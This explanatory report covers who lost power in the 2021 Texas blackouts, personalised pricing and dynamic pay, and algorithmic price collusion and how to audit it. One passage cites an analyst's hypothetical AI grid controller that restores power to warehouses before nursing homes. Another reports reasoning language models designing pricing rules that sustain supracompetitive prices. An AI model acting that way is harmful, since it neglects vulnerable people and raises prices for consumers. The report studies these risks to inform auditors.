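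This was mainly a shortage of generation, so minimising the total cut would have done little to determine which neighbourhoods lost power. ERCOT ordered how much power to cut, and the utilities that own the local wires made the cuts. A utility normally disconnects a whole circuit rather than a single household, so a family that shares a circuit with a hospital may keep its heating while a family two streets away loses it.

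The utilities had planned to rotate the outages. Nejat, Solitare and colleagues (2022), in *Equitable Community Resilience*, report that each blackout should have lasted less than an hour, but that some lasted a couple of days. This happened partly because operators were trying not to disconnect two groups of circuits, which NERC describes. The first group served hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. The second, carrying at least 25 per cent of the load, was reserved for automatic shedding, an emergency system that disconnects customers within moments if the grid's frequency drops too far.

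Rough arithmetic shows why that made rotating outages so hard. If the critical circuits carried another 25 per cent of the load, operators could rotate outages among only the remaining half, and a 28 per cent cut in total load would keep more than half of that remainder dark at any moment. In practice, operators had to disconnect some of the circuits meant for automatic shedding, so less load could have been shed automatically if the frequency had fallen.

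The list of protected customers also left out most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed, so some lost power during the cuts. Gas-fired power stations then received less fuel, which made the shortage worse. NERC could not establish how much worse, because the cold was also shutting down gas sites. The omission made it harder for operators to keep the grid running, so they had a strong reason to correct it. They had no such reason to act when some neighbourhoods were without power for longer than others. Texas passed a law that June to identify and protect critical gas sites.

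Oncor, Texas's largest power distributor, said that technical factors determined where the controlled outages fell and denied that wealthy parts of Dallas had escaped them. E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* also reports a complaint from Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity that utilities make such decisions with very little oversight. Both accounts could be true. A technical rule can still hit some groups harder than others, and an outsider can't check the rule without records of each circuit.

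### Who lost power in Texas

Researchers did not have those records, so they looked for other traces of the outages. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) compared satellite images of night-time lights during the storm with images from the previous 13 months. It covered the whole state, divided into areas that mostly had fewer than 2,000 residents. In predominantly white areas, 18 to 19 per cent of people lost power, compared with 33 per cent in the areas with the largest minority populations. UMass Amherst had announced an early version of the analysis, which found that areas with a high share of minority residents were four times as likely to suffer an outage. The later paper puts the ratio between 1.5 and 3. The satellite method missed about a quarter of the outage areas that sensors detected around Houston.

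Household reports are consistent with this. In *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) surveyed 753 households by telephone in eight metropolitan areas. After adjusting for income, housing, the severity of the cold and other factors, they estimated an average outage of 58.6 hours for Black householders and 34.8 hours for white householders. Only 81 of the householders were Black, and all were recalling events from five months earlier, so the exact gap is uncertain.

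The evidence on income is much less consistent. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) used phone activity as a proxy for power in the 786 census tracts of Harris County, which includes most of Houston. In the 106 tracts where activity fell furthest, median household income was $40,853, compared with $56,429 across the county. But phone activity also falls when people leave home or stay away from work, so it was not a pure measure of lost power.

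In Shah's raw figures, outages affected 22 to 24 per cent of people at every income level. After Shah allowed for race, county and other factors, the odds of an outage rose by about 7.8 per cent for each extra $10,000 of median income. The increase was concentrated in areas with large minority populations, and the wealthiest of these were the most likely to lose power. Grineski and colleagues found no significant effect of income.

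These results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues compared poor and rich tracts in one county without separating income from race, whereas Shah tried to separate them, as did Grineski and colleagues. The three studies also measured different things: a drop in phone activity, darkness on particular nights and hours without power. All three found a racial gap, so that finding is safer than the income gap. The evidence does not justify telling an auditor that poor areas in general lost more power.

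Housing may explain some of the pattern. Nejat and colleagues compared satellite images of Harris County from before and during the storm. Tracts that lost power had more apartment blocks, fewer owner-occupiers and more people who commuted by public transport. They had somewhat more Hispanic residents, but not significantly more Black residents. The researchers chose their cut-off for an outage partly because it produced the most statistically significant results, which makes false positives more likely. But the difference in housing type appeared at every cut-off they tried, so it is less likely to be a false positive. In a separate analysis, they found that richer and whiter counties recovered faster, but they call those results inconclusive.

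Coleman and colleagues found that inequality was 3 to 19 per cent greater in the planned outages during Uri in Texas than in the outages caused by Hurricane Ida, which brought down lines in Louisiana later in 2021. However, they used phone activity by census tract for Texas and a power company's reports by postal area for Louisiana. Differences between the two methods could account for a gap of that size.

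None of these studies shows that an optimisation program picked out minority neighbourhoods. Shah lists other possible causes of the racial gap, including where power stations and lines failed, years of uneven investment, and bias in utilities' decisions about what to disconnect. A critical facility in an area cut the odds of an outage by only 16 per cent, too little to explain the gap. To separate the causes, an auditor would need each utility's circuit map, its list of protected customers and a log of every disconnection with the reason for it. The simulations show that software can concentrate cuts without human involvement, but the cuts in Texas were very unequal even though people chose the circuits.

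### Who pays when power is short

Once the station in A has failed, no station can deliver another megawatt-hour there, so a rule has to set the price during the shortage. The rule may be a penalty like the one in Fang and colleagues' model, or a legal cap. In Texas in February 2021, the wholesale cap was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and the state's utility regulator ordered ERCOT to hold prices at that cap while load shedding continued. At that price, or $9 per kilowatt-hour, a home that used 40 kilowatt-hours in a day would owe $360.

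Most Texas households had fixed rates and did not pay this price directly. The retailer Griddy charged its customers wholesale prices, and some received bills for thousands of dollars. Its customers owed nothing for the hours their power was off, but those who kept power and used it for heating could owe a great deal. Households with fixed rates were still not fully protected, because Texas later allowed companies to borrow against their losses from the storm and recover the money from customers over many years.

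High prices during a shortage reward power stations that keep running and encourage customers to use less. But a customer without power can't use any less, and someone in a freezing house can cut back only so much.

Time-varying tariffs apply a milder form of the same idea every day. Suppose a utility replaces a flat rate of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour with 40 cents at peak times and 15 cents otherwise. A household that uses 20 per cent of its electricity at peak times pays the same as before. One that uses 30 per cent pays an average of 22.5 cents, or 12.5 per cent more, and one that uses 10 per cent pays 12.5 per cent less. The household with the higher bill can get back to an average of 20 cents by moving a third of its peak use to other hours. That is easy for someone who can run the washing machine at night, but may be impossible for someone who depends on medical equipment.

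Income alone therefore doesn't determine who gains. A poor household without air conditioning may use little electricity at peak times and save money, while another with someone at home all day may pay more. If one bill falls by as much as the other rises, the average for poor households won't change. An auditor should use meter readings to calculate each customer's bill under both tariffs, and look at the largest increases as well as the averages.

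### How much of this AI controls

Neither scheduling nor minimum load shedding needs modern AI. Sundar and colleagues solved their versions with conventional optimisation software, and in Texas human operators ordered the cuts. The energy analyst Brandon Owens writes in an opinion piece for the trade publication Utility Dive that some control centres already use AI to balance small, scattered energy sources, identify faults and forecast stress on the grid. Forecasts and fault warnings can influence what operators do while leaving the decision to them. Balancing comes closer to direct control, but Owens doesn't name the control centres or say how much authority the software has. As of 2026 there is little public evidence that AI alone decides which customers on a live grid lose power.

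Owens expects that to change, and imagines an AI model that restores power to warehouses before nursing homes after an outage because its only goal is economic productivity. A conventional solver given that goal could do the same, but an auditor could read the goal in its written formula. With a trained model, the auditor would have to find out what behaviour the training had rewarded, and then test whether the model had learned it.

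## How software sets a price or a wage for each person

During a shortage, a grid's pricing rule charges everyone at the same place the same amount. Software that sells to people one at a time, through an app or a website, can quote each of them a different price. Its objective function is usually profit:

profit = (p − c) × q(p),

where p is the price, c the cost of supplying one more unit and q(p) the number of units that sell at that price. Customers enter this formula only through q(p), which depends on whether they buy. How badly they need the product, and what they give up to pay for it, are omitted values.

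### The pricing loop

To maximise profit, the software needs an estimate of q(p), which is how demand responds to price. A company collects data on its customers, makes the estimate, charges the price that looks most profitable, runs trials to improve the estimate, and then starts again. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) carried out every step with ZipRecruiter, a company that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates.

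ZipRecruiter usually charged small employers $99 a month. In September 2015 it showed each of 7,867 new customers one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random, which let economists attribute differences in sales to the price. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only about a quarter.

When registering, each customer had answered questions about things such as its location, type of business and the benefits it offered employees. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables and fitted a model to predict how likely each customer was to subscribe at any given price. According to the model, the best single price was $327, while the best personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499, so they capped the personalised prices at that amount for the next trial.

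That trial randomly assigned new customers to the old price, a single price of $249 or a personalised price. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at the old price, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so revenue is close to profit. About four-fifths of the gain from personalised pricing over the old price therefore came from charging everyone more, and the remaining difference between $37.79 and $41.59 could have been due to chance. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 and was still charging that in 2021.

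### Dynamic prices, personalised prices and price tests

In public debate, people often confuse three pricing practices. Dynamic pricing changes a price over time with supply, demand or other conditions, so two people asking for the same thing at the same moment can get the same quote. Personalised pricing, which US lawmakers often call surveillance pricing, sets a price for a person or group using data about them. In a randomised price test, a company shows people different prices at random to learn how demand responds. ZipRecruiter's first trial was only a randomised test, and its second also used personalised prices.

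Customers can't easily tell which of these they have encountered. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) recount in *Does everyone have a price?* how a regular Amazon customer deleted his cookies in 2000 and saw the price of a DVD drop. It looked as though Amazon was charging loyal customers more. Amazon replied that it had been testing random discounts, and gave refunds to people who had paid more than the average.

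A random price test gives everyone the same chance of seeing a high price, so it doesn't single anyone out. But a company can use the results to build a demand model, and later use that model to single people out. The practices can also overlap. For example, a ride-hailing app could raise every fare when it rains and raise one rider's fare a little more.

### The markup rule

Suppose a seller raises its price by 1 per cent and its sales fall by e per cent. Economists call e the price elasticity of demand. The seller gains 1 per cent of p on each unit it still sells, but loses the margin, p − c, on e per cent of its units. Profit peaks where the gain and the loss are equal:

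p = e × (p − c), which rearranges to p = c·e/(e − 1).

If the product costs 10 to supply to either buyer, the seller charges 15 to a buyer with an e of 3 and twice as much, 30, to a buyer with an e of 1.5. The seller gains nothing by raising the price of 15 by another 1 per cent, because that would add 0.15 to each sale but lose 3 per cent of sales at a margin of 5 each, which also comes to 0.15.

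The rule works only where e is above 1. If e stayed at or below 1, every increase in price would raise profit and there would be no best price. In practice, e tends to rise with the price. Dubé and Misra estimated it at 0.33 when ZipRecruiter charged $99, 0.82 at $249 and 1.15 at $399. With a cost close to zero, the first form of the rule puts peak profit where e equals 1, and the estimated best price of $327 does fall between $249 and $399.

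A buyer's price elasticity, e, depends heavily on the buyer's alternatives. Someone with a car and four supermarkets nearby can go elsewhere when one raises its prices, but someone without a car who lives beside the only shop for miles will mostly have to pay. A profit-maximising seller that can tell the two apart will charge the second shopper more. Urgency has the same effect, because a person in a hurry has no time to look around.

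When consumers cannot compare prices, e also falls. Hedges (2026) argued to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that a market economy gives the best results only if consumers can compare prices objectively and switch. That is harder when they cannot infer their own price from what a neighbour paid. ZipRecruiter's customers had to finish registering before they saw any price.

Low income often lowers the price, because people on tight budgets are more likely to go without when a price rises. ZipRecruiter's model, for example, gave somewhat lower prices to firms that offered their employees fewer benefits. But in 2012 the office-supply chain Staples adjusted its online prices to customers' locations, and people in high-income areas got the lower prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that Staples did not intend this. A rule that cut prices near rivals' shops would produce the same pattern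 if those shops were mostly in richer areas. And if nobody can do without a product, such as an essential medicine, a poor buyer may be no more sensitive to its price than a rich buyer until the poor buyer can no longer afford it.

### What companies collect and infer

The US Federal Trade Commission (2025) examined documents from six companies that supply pricing and customer-profiling tools or advice, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing-software firm Revionics. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, such as grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos. Some of the tools use sales records and rivals' prices to set prices for whole groups of stores. Others can track a shopper's location, past purchases, mouse movements, abandoned baskets and how much of a video the shopper watched. A company could then infer that someone who sorts products by lowest price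 is short of money.

Many of these tools leave the listed price alone and change the discounts or the order of the products. In one of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway. In another, a retailer infers that a parent who chooses fast delivery for infant formula is rushed and less sensitive to price. The pharmacy's regular customers pay more than those who get the promotion, but an auditor who compared only listed prices would miss the difference.

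These examples are hypothetical, because the FTC may not reveal the companies' confidential information. Its staff did not establish how the tools affect prices. The suppliers advertised revenue growth of 2 to 5 per cent and margin increases of 1 to 4 per cent, but they had an interest in impressive figures. Some disputed that their products set individual prices, and Revionics told The Record that it does not use individual consumer data in any way. The commissioners voted 3–2 to let staff publish. Ferguson (2025), who dissented, argued that the staff should have been allowed to finish a full report first. The study is good evidence of what the tools can do, but it doesn't show how often shops use them to charge individuals different prices.

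Customers who hide their own data may still be charged a personalised price. Lin, Duan and Huang (2024), in *Learning From Social Interactions*, model a seller that infers what a buyer will pay from the purchases of friends with similar tastes. Buyers who want the product badly have a reason to interact less with those friends online. But they then lose some of the pleasure of that contact, and the seller allows for possible deception when it sets prices, so they can end up worse off than if they had hidden nothing.

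### Setting pay in the same way

A platform that buys labour can use the same method in reverse. Let v be the fare for a job, w the worker's fee and s the percentage rise in the number of workers who accept when the fee rises by 1 per cent. Raising the fee by 1 per cent costs the platform 1 per cent of w on every job, and brings in s per cent more jobs worth v − w each. The most profitable fee is therefore

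w = s × (v − w), or w = v·s/(s + 1).

For a fare of £20, workers with an s of 4 get £16 and workers with an s of 1 get £10. Workers who have other offers, or who can afford to wait for a better job, have a high s. Those who need this week's rent have a low s because they will accept almost any offer, so the formula sets their pay lower.

Under a fixed commission, a platform can't charge the rider more without also paying the driver more. At 25 per cent, the driver gets £15 from a £20 fare. If the platform sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, it can quote £24 to a rider with few alternatives and offer £13 to a driver with few alternatives. It then keeps £11 instead of £5, and its take rate (the share of the customer's payment that it keeps) rises from 25 to 46 per cent.

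*The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress, presents the accounts of 11 platform workers. Mehmet, who drives for Uber in London, earned £12.50 from a trip for which his passenger paid £25. He has about six seconds to accept each job, which leaves little time to work out whether it pays. Another driver, Khurram, now works twelve hours a day instead of ten to keep up his income. Sharp also cites a study of Uber drivers' records in which the company's share of fares rose after it introduced dynamic pay in 2023.

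The unions want the practice banned, and 11 accounts can't show how common such trips are. A platform that takes half of one fare may take much less of another. But the drivers are partly complaining about unpredictability, which the platform's average share of fares would not measure. Mehmet used to go out aiming to earn a certain amount, and now says he leaves it to fate. If rent is due on Friday, a driver who earns £700 one week and £300 the next is worse off than one who earns £500 in both.

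### What happens when a platform sets both sides

The Prague ride-hailing platform Liftago can be used to separate the effect of setting fares and fees from the effect of using personal data. Liftago runs a quick auction in which nearby taxi drivers bid for a trip, and the rider chooses among bids that differ in price and waiting time. The platform keeps 10 per cent. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 million ride requests to simulate what would happen if Liftago set the fares and the drivers' fees itself.

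The researchers measured the effect on riders by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price. Someone who would pay $30 for a ride that costs $22 has a surplus of $8. In the first simulation, riders' total surplus fell by 36 per cent even though the platform used no data about individual riders. Drivers' profits, meaning what they earn beyond the value of their other options, fell by 74 per cent. Riders also turned down every offer on 49 per cent of requests, compared with 36 per cent under the auction.

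Adding personal data changed much less. Total consumer surplus fell by a further 2.5 per cent, but 62.5 per cent of riders were better off than in the first simulation, because the platform lowered fares for people who might otherwise have refused the trip. Drivers' profits rose by 11 per cent as more trips went ahead. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting time, while the least sensitive lost about half of theirs.

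These results suggest that a platform's power over both sides of the market can do far more damage than its data on riders. But a majority of riders gain from personalisation only if the platform has already taken control of prices. Together, the two changes would leave riders' total surplus about 38 per cent lower than under the auction. The simulation also assumes that drivers stay, which is reasonable for Liftago because it provides only a small part of their income. Drivers on a dominant platform would have more reason to leave after a cut of that size, which would limit the cuts the platform could make. However, they might also have fewer other places to work.

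Liftago could get some of the benefit without personal data. In another simulation, it charged all riders more for a quicker pickup and less for a slower one. This produced about two-thirds of the extra profit it could make by estimating each rider's impatience, and riders as a group did slightly better than under uniform pricing.

### Who gains from a personalised price

The economic case for personalised pricing is that a single price shuts some people out. If the seller in the earlier example had to charge both buyers the same, it would choose a price between 15 and 30. Personalisation lowers the price for the buyer with more alternatives and raises it for the other. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that total welfare generally rises only if the lower prices bring in many new customers. In the Prague simulations, lower prices brought in more riders, and the combined surplus of riders,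 drivers and platform rose by about 5 per cent.

Dubé and Misra predicted that 12 per cent of ZipRecruiter's prospective customers would subscribe whether the company charged everyone $327 or used personalised prices without a cap. Personalised prices would raise profit by 19 per cent, or about $7.50 per prospective customer, but reduce consumer surplus by 25 per cent, or about $24. Customers would therefore lose roughly three times as much as ZipRecruiter gained.

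Even so, 63 per cent of the customers would have paid less than $327. Most of the loss fell on a minority with a high willingness to pay, so whether personalised pricing is better overall depends on how one weighs gains against losses. When Dubé and Misra gave extra weight to customers with little surplus, personalised pricing was the better option. However, a customer with little surplus isn't necessarily poor, and all of these customers were businesses.

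The baseline matters here too, because ZipRecruiter never adopted the $327 price. Half of the uncapped personalised prices were at least $277, so most customers would have done better with the $249 that the company charged. Nobody's personalised price was as low as the original $99. The 25 per cent loss is also uncertain, because about a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price tested.

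The managers' $499 cap reduced the predicted loss of consumer surplus from 25 to 2 per cent. Profit was still 8 per cent higher than at a single price of $327, although the company gave up more than half of its gain from personalisation. Restricting the data was less reliable, because in some of Dubé and Misra's simulations, preventing the software from using certain facts about customers reduced consumer surplus even further.

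CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that sellers with imperfect data tend to price below their best guess of what a customer will pay, for fear of losing the sale. On this view, personalised pricing mostly means discounts for price-sensitive people, who often have low incomes. The argument fits the smaller firms among ZipRecruiter's customers reasonably well. It is weaker for the rushed parent or the shopper without a car, since neither looks sensitive to price.

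### Surge pricing, need and emergencies

Ride-hailing companies use a form of dynamic pricing called surge pricing, which raises fares when many people in an area want rides at once. Higher fares put off some riders and attract more drivers. If fares stayed fixed, nearby cars would be taken quickly, so other riders would wait longer and drivers would spend more time travelling to distant pickups.

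Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to compare surge pricing with a uniform price set by the company. For every $100 that riders spent, surge pricing made them $3.57 better off, while drivers lost 98 cents and Uber lost 50 cents in current profit. Riders at every income level gained. Drivers who worked long hours, especially women, lost the most. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes research on two Chinese cities, which found that surge pricing can raise drivers' total income, but that part-time drivers benefit most and full-time drivers least. Both findings about drivers make sense if part-timers can choose to work only when fares are high.

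Al-Chanati and Iyer (2021) found that surge pricing in Austin, Texas, slightly reduced consumer surplus or left it unchanged during the day, but produced large gains for riders, drivers and the platform late at night.

This is a good defence of surge pricing as a general policy, but consumer surplus is a poor measure of need. Suppose one car is left on a stormy night. One person would pay $80 to avoid missing a flight, and another can find only $30 to get to a hospital. Giving the car to the first person produces more surplus, because willingness to pay depends on the ability to pay. Castillo found that every income group gains on average, but a few people could still suffer serious losses on a few nights.

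The argument that higher prices increase supply is also weaker in emergencies. A surge fare can bring out more drivers on a busy Saturday, but may bring out very few during a flood that has closed the roads. The argument often doesn't apply to personalised pricing, since charging one hurried parent more for infant formula doesn't put more of it on the shelves.

Surge fares also give companies information they could use to personalise prices. Because the same trip costs different amounts at different times, economists can estimate the most riders would have paid. *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*, a review of the research, cites an estimate by Cohen and colleagues that UberX, Uber's standard service, gave riders $1.60 of surplus for every dollar they spent. A company with accurate estimates for each rider could try to take much of that surplus.

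### What people consider fair

Public opinion of these practices is much less favourable than the findings of the welfare studies. In Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), a representative survey of 2,183 US adults, 41 per cent wanted the law to keep ride-hailing prices the same regardless of demand. Another 32 per cent would allow surge pricing with a fixed maximum, and only 6 per cent would allow it without one. In the same survey, 59 per cent said most or all of the extra money should go to the driver, and 2 per cent said the company. A platform that sets fares and fees separately can keep most or all of that money itself.

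Personalised prices are unpopular too. More than 80 per cent of the Dutch adults whom Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed in 2016 considered it unfair and unacceptable for an online shop to charge people different prices for the same product. About 65 per cent still objected when the difference was described as a discount. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026), 72 per cent of US voters said they would accept smaller discounts if everyone got the same price. Groundwork campaigns against personalised pricing, and the grocery-delivery company Instacart dropped its price tests after Groundwork investigated it. Opinion was more divided in a poll reported in Manchester Times' *Is ‘surveillance pricing’ the next retail nightmare?*, where 30 per cent of respondents thought personalised pricing could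 be fairer and 33 per cent expected no difference.

People seem to object less when they know the pricing rule and can choose whether to take part. In a second Dutch survey, 44 per cent found supermarket discounts for loyalty-card holders clearly acceptable and 12 per cent clearly unacceptable. For a hotel website that charged Apple users more, the figures were 2 and 77 per cent. Consumer Reports found a similar split in the United States, where 52 per cent accepted ride discounts based on a customer's habits, such as how often they used the service, but only 9 per cent accepted discounts based on other personal data, such as income, gender or type of phone. But a loyalty card can feed the same profiling software as a tracking cookie, so some people may approve of a discount without knowing what it involves.

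## How pricing algorithms can keep prices high together, and how their records are tested

A buyer quoted a high personalised price can often go to another seller, but that helps only if the other seller charges less, and pricing programs can learn not to undercut each other. In simulations, pairs of pricing algorithms have settled on supracompetitive prices, meaning prices higher than competition would produce. Each algorithm was maximising its own profit, and the two had not been told to cooperate and exchanged no messages.

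### Why undercutting can stop paying

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses an experimental market in which two sellers offer the same product to 60 customers. Customers buy from whichever seller is cheaper and will pay at most 4. Prices are whole numbers and supply costs nothing. If both sellers charge 4, each serves 30 customers and earns 120 a round. If one cuts its price to 3, it serves all 60 and earns 180.

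Now suppose the rival reacts to a cut by charging 1 in the next round, and goes back to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. The seller that cuts its price earns 180 in the first round and 30 in the second, a total of 210. It would have earned 240 by keeping its price unchanged, so it no longer gains from the cut.

Software can find a strategy like this by trial and error. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation s, such as the prices both sellers charged last time, and each column is a price p that the software could charge next. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the profit that will follow, including profit in later rounds. After charging p and earning π, the software updates the entry:

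Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the prices p′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and δ sets how much next round's profit is worth compared with this round's. If undercutting tends to lead to low-profit situations, its entry falls even though the cut itself is profitable. The software tries many prices at random early on, and later mostly picks the price with the highest entry. Q-learning programs trained against each other in the market above learned the strategy of charging 4, punishing a cut with a price of 1, and then returning to 4.

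### The 2020 simulation and the dispute about it

The best-known simulation of this kind is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three other economists. In it, two Q-learning programs sold similar but not identical products and remembered only the last price each had charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the simulation and trained 1,024 pairs of programs. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, where neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, was about 1.47. Sellers acting as a monopoly would have charged about 1.93. The programs ended up charging 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

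Calvano's group had also forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round. In the rebuilt version, the rival cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 of them both programs then returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average. The forced cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, which is how Calvano's group interpreted it.

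Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the interpretation is wrong. They switched learning off and forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price, just as it had after an undercut. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so their return after an undercut isn't evidence of a deliberate response. Most importantly, the best available departure from the high prices would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. On this account, the high prices last because neither program tries the profitable departures.

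This is strong evidence against the punishment explanation in the most famous simulation, but prices there were still high. High prices don't require punishment. In a simulation in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), the Q-learning sellers had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish one another. They still usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, when the most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, because the programs misestimated what each price would earn. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) traces high prices to a related fault, sellers' use of a wrong model of demand. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) trained Q-learning sellers in 960 simulated markets under 16 sets of conditions. Under all 16, buyers were worse off on average than at competitive prices.

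The choice of remedy depends on what keeps prices high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. Making sellers change software might therefore lower prices, but perhaps not for long, since Calvano's programs partly recovered their profits when they could keep learning with a new partner. Another option is to restrict the data the algorithms use. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), when sellers change their prices at different times, the outcome depends strongly on what information the algorithms use to set prices.

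There is less evidence from real markets. Normann and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found significantly higher margins where both stations in a two-station market used pricing algorithms. Where only one did, margins were similar to those under human pricing. These findings are consistent with the simulations, although margins alone cannot show what the software had learned.

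### People who adopt or override the software

Simulations usually assume that every seller leaves pricing entirely to an algorithm. Normann and colleagues tested what happens when people make the decisions. They divided 300 participants equally among three versions of the 60-customer market, and each person played five games of many rounds for money. In the first version, participants set their own prices. In the second, they could hand their pricing to the trained algorithm at the start of each game. In the third, they could follow the algorithm's recommendations or override them. Everyone had practised against the algorithm, and those offered it had seen how well it performed in an earlier experiment.

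Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. Adoption was higher when participants could override the algorithm, and fell as they gained experience. In the first game, the option to hand over pricing raised the average market price from 2.52 to 3.16. By the last game, people without an algorithm had learned to cooperate and had the highest average price, at 3.12, compared with about 2.7 where people could hand over pricing and 2.2 where they could take recommendations.

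When both sellers let algorithms set their prices, the price stayed at 4. But about half of the markets in that group had an algorithm on one side and a person on the other. In 35 per cent of these mixed markets, the person undercut the algorithm by charging 3, matched its punishment price of 1 to reset it, and then undercut it again. This strategy earns the person an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from cooperating, but leaves the algorithm's user with 15. Those users actually earned about 21 a round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, and this discouraged people from adopting the algorithm again. Normann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a wish to beat the opponent.

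In the recommendation group, people often ignored the advice. The algorithm would not recommend a price of 4 again until both sellers had charged 1, so a punishment that should have lasted one round could last up to 21.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that collusive software always raises prices. It is weaker evidence that letting managers override the software will protect customers, because a pricing manager whose bonus depends on profit might be less willing to lose money to beat a rival.

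### People who design the rules

Many small online sellers use simpler tools called repricers, which follow if-then rules that the seller chooses on a dashboard. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had 966 people design such rules. Each rule specified a starting price and how to change it after winning or losing a sale. Each person played five games against the same opponent and could revise their rule only between games. In each game, the two players' rules competed for 50 periods at prices between 2 and 10, where 2 was the competitive price. The dashboard offered different options to different groups of participants.

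| What the dashboard offered | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Rule-building tools only | 3.43 |
| Neutral advice from a chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that reinforced it | 4.15 |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| The warning and a one-click rule that matches the rival, with advice to start at 10 | 5.28 |

The neutral chatbot made no significant difference, but every design that included the warning raised prices. With the one-click option, 40 per cent of the rules were of the matching type, compared with 8 per cent with only the basic tools. Part of the effect came from both sellers seeing the same advice. When Hillenbrand and colleagues replayed first-game rules from the one-click group against rules from people with only the basic tools, the average price rose by 0.63, well short of the 1.85 in the main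 comparison.

In both experiments, people could use a strategy that could keep prices high. Prices ended up lower when people could intervene during the game, and higher when they had to commit to a rule for 50 periods. Commitment is a plausible explanation because it prevented people from undercutting on impulse, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models design the rules. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than people using the basic tools. GLM-5, with reasoning on, produced higher prices than any human group. Pairs drawn only from reasoning models averaged 5.20, close to the result for people with the one-click option. The newest model tested dates from February 2026, so these results may be a poor guide to current models.

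### Calibrated regret

None of these sellers made an agreement, which US courts generally require to find illegal collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) therefore proposes testing whether a seller charges roughly what is best for itself, given what its customers and rivals are doing, rather than looking for an agreement or a punishment strategy. A competing seller would pass this test. If a seller keeps charging 10 when 8 would have earned it more, it is either pricing badly or declining to compete.

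The test measures calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it posted, wherever it posted it, with a better one. Let pₜ be the price posted in round t, xₜ(p) the probability of a sale in that round at price p, and c the cost of supplying a unit. A replacement rule σ turns each posted price into another price, or leaves it as it is. Over T rounds,

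regret(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)].

Suppose a seller posts 10 in every round and sells with probability 0.4, while a price of 8 would have sold with probability 0.9. Which price earns more profit depends on the seller's cost.

| Cost per unit | Profit a round at 10 | Profit a round at 8 | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 2.2 |
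| 6.4 | 3.6 × 0.4 = 1.44 | 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 |

At a cost of 7, switching to a price of 8 would lose 0.3 a round. The regret is 0 rather than −0.3 because σ can leave the price unchanged.

A seller can have no calibrated regret even when its prices rise and fall with its rivals'. Hotels in a business district, for example, all face more demand on weekdays. If each hotel already charges its best price for weekdays and its best price for weekends, it couldn't earn more by replacing either price with another. A test that failed every seller whose prices move with its rivals' would fail these hotels for responding to demand.

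### What the auditor records and calculates

The seller's software has to choose its prices partly at random. For each round, it records the probability it assigned to every available price, the price it posted and the resulting sales. The auditor doesn't need the source code or any information about rivals. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because sellers keep their intellectual property and can keep improving their software.

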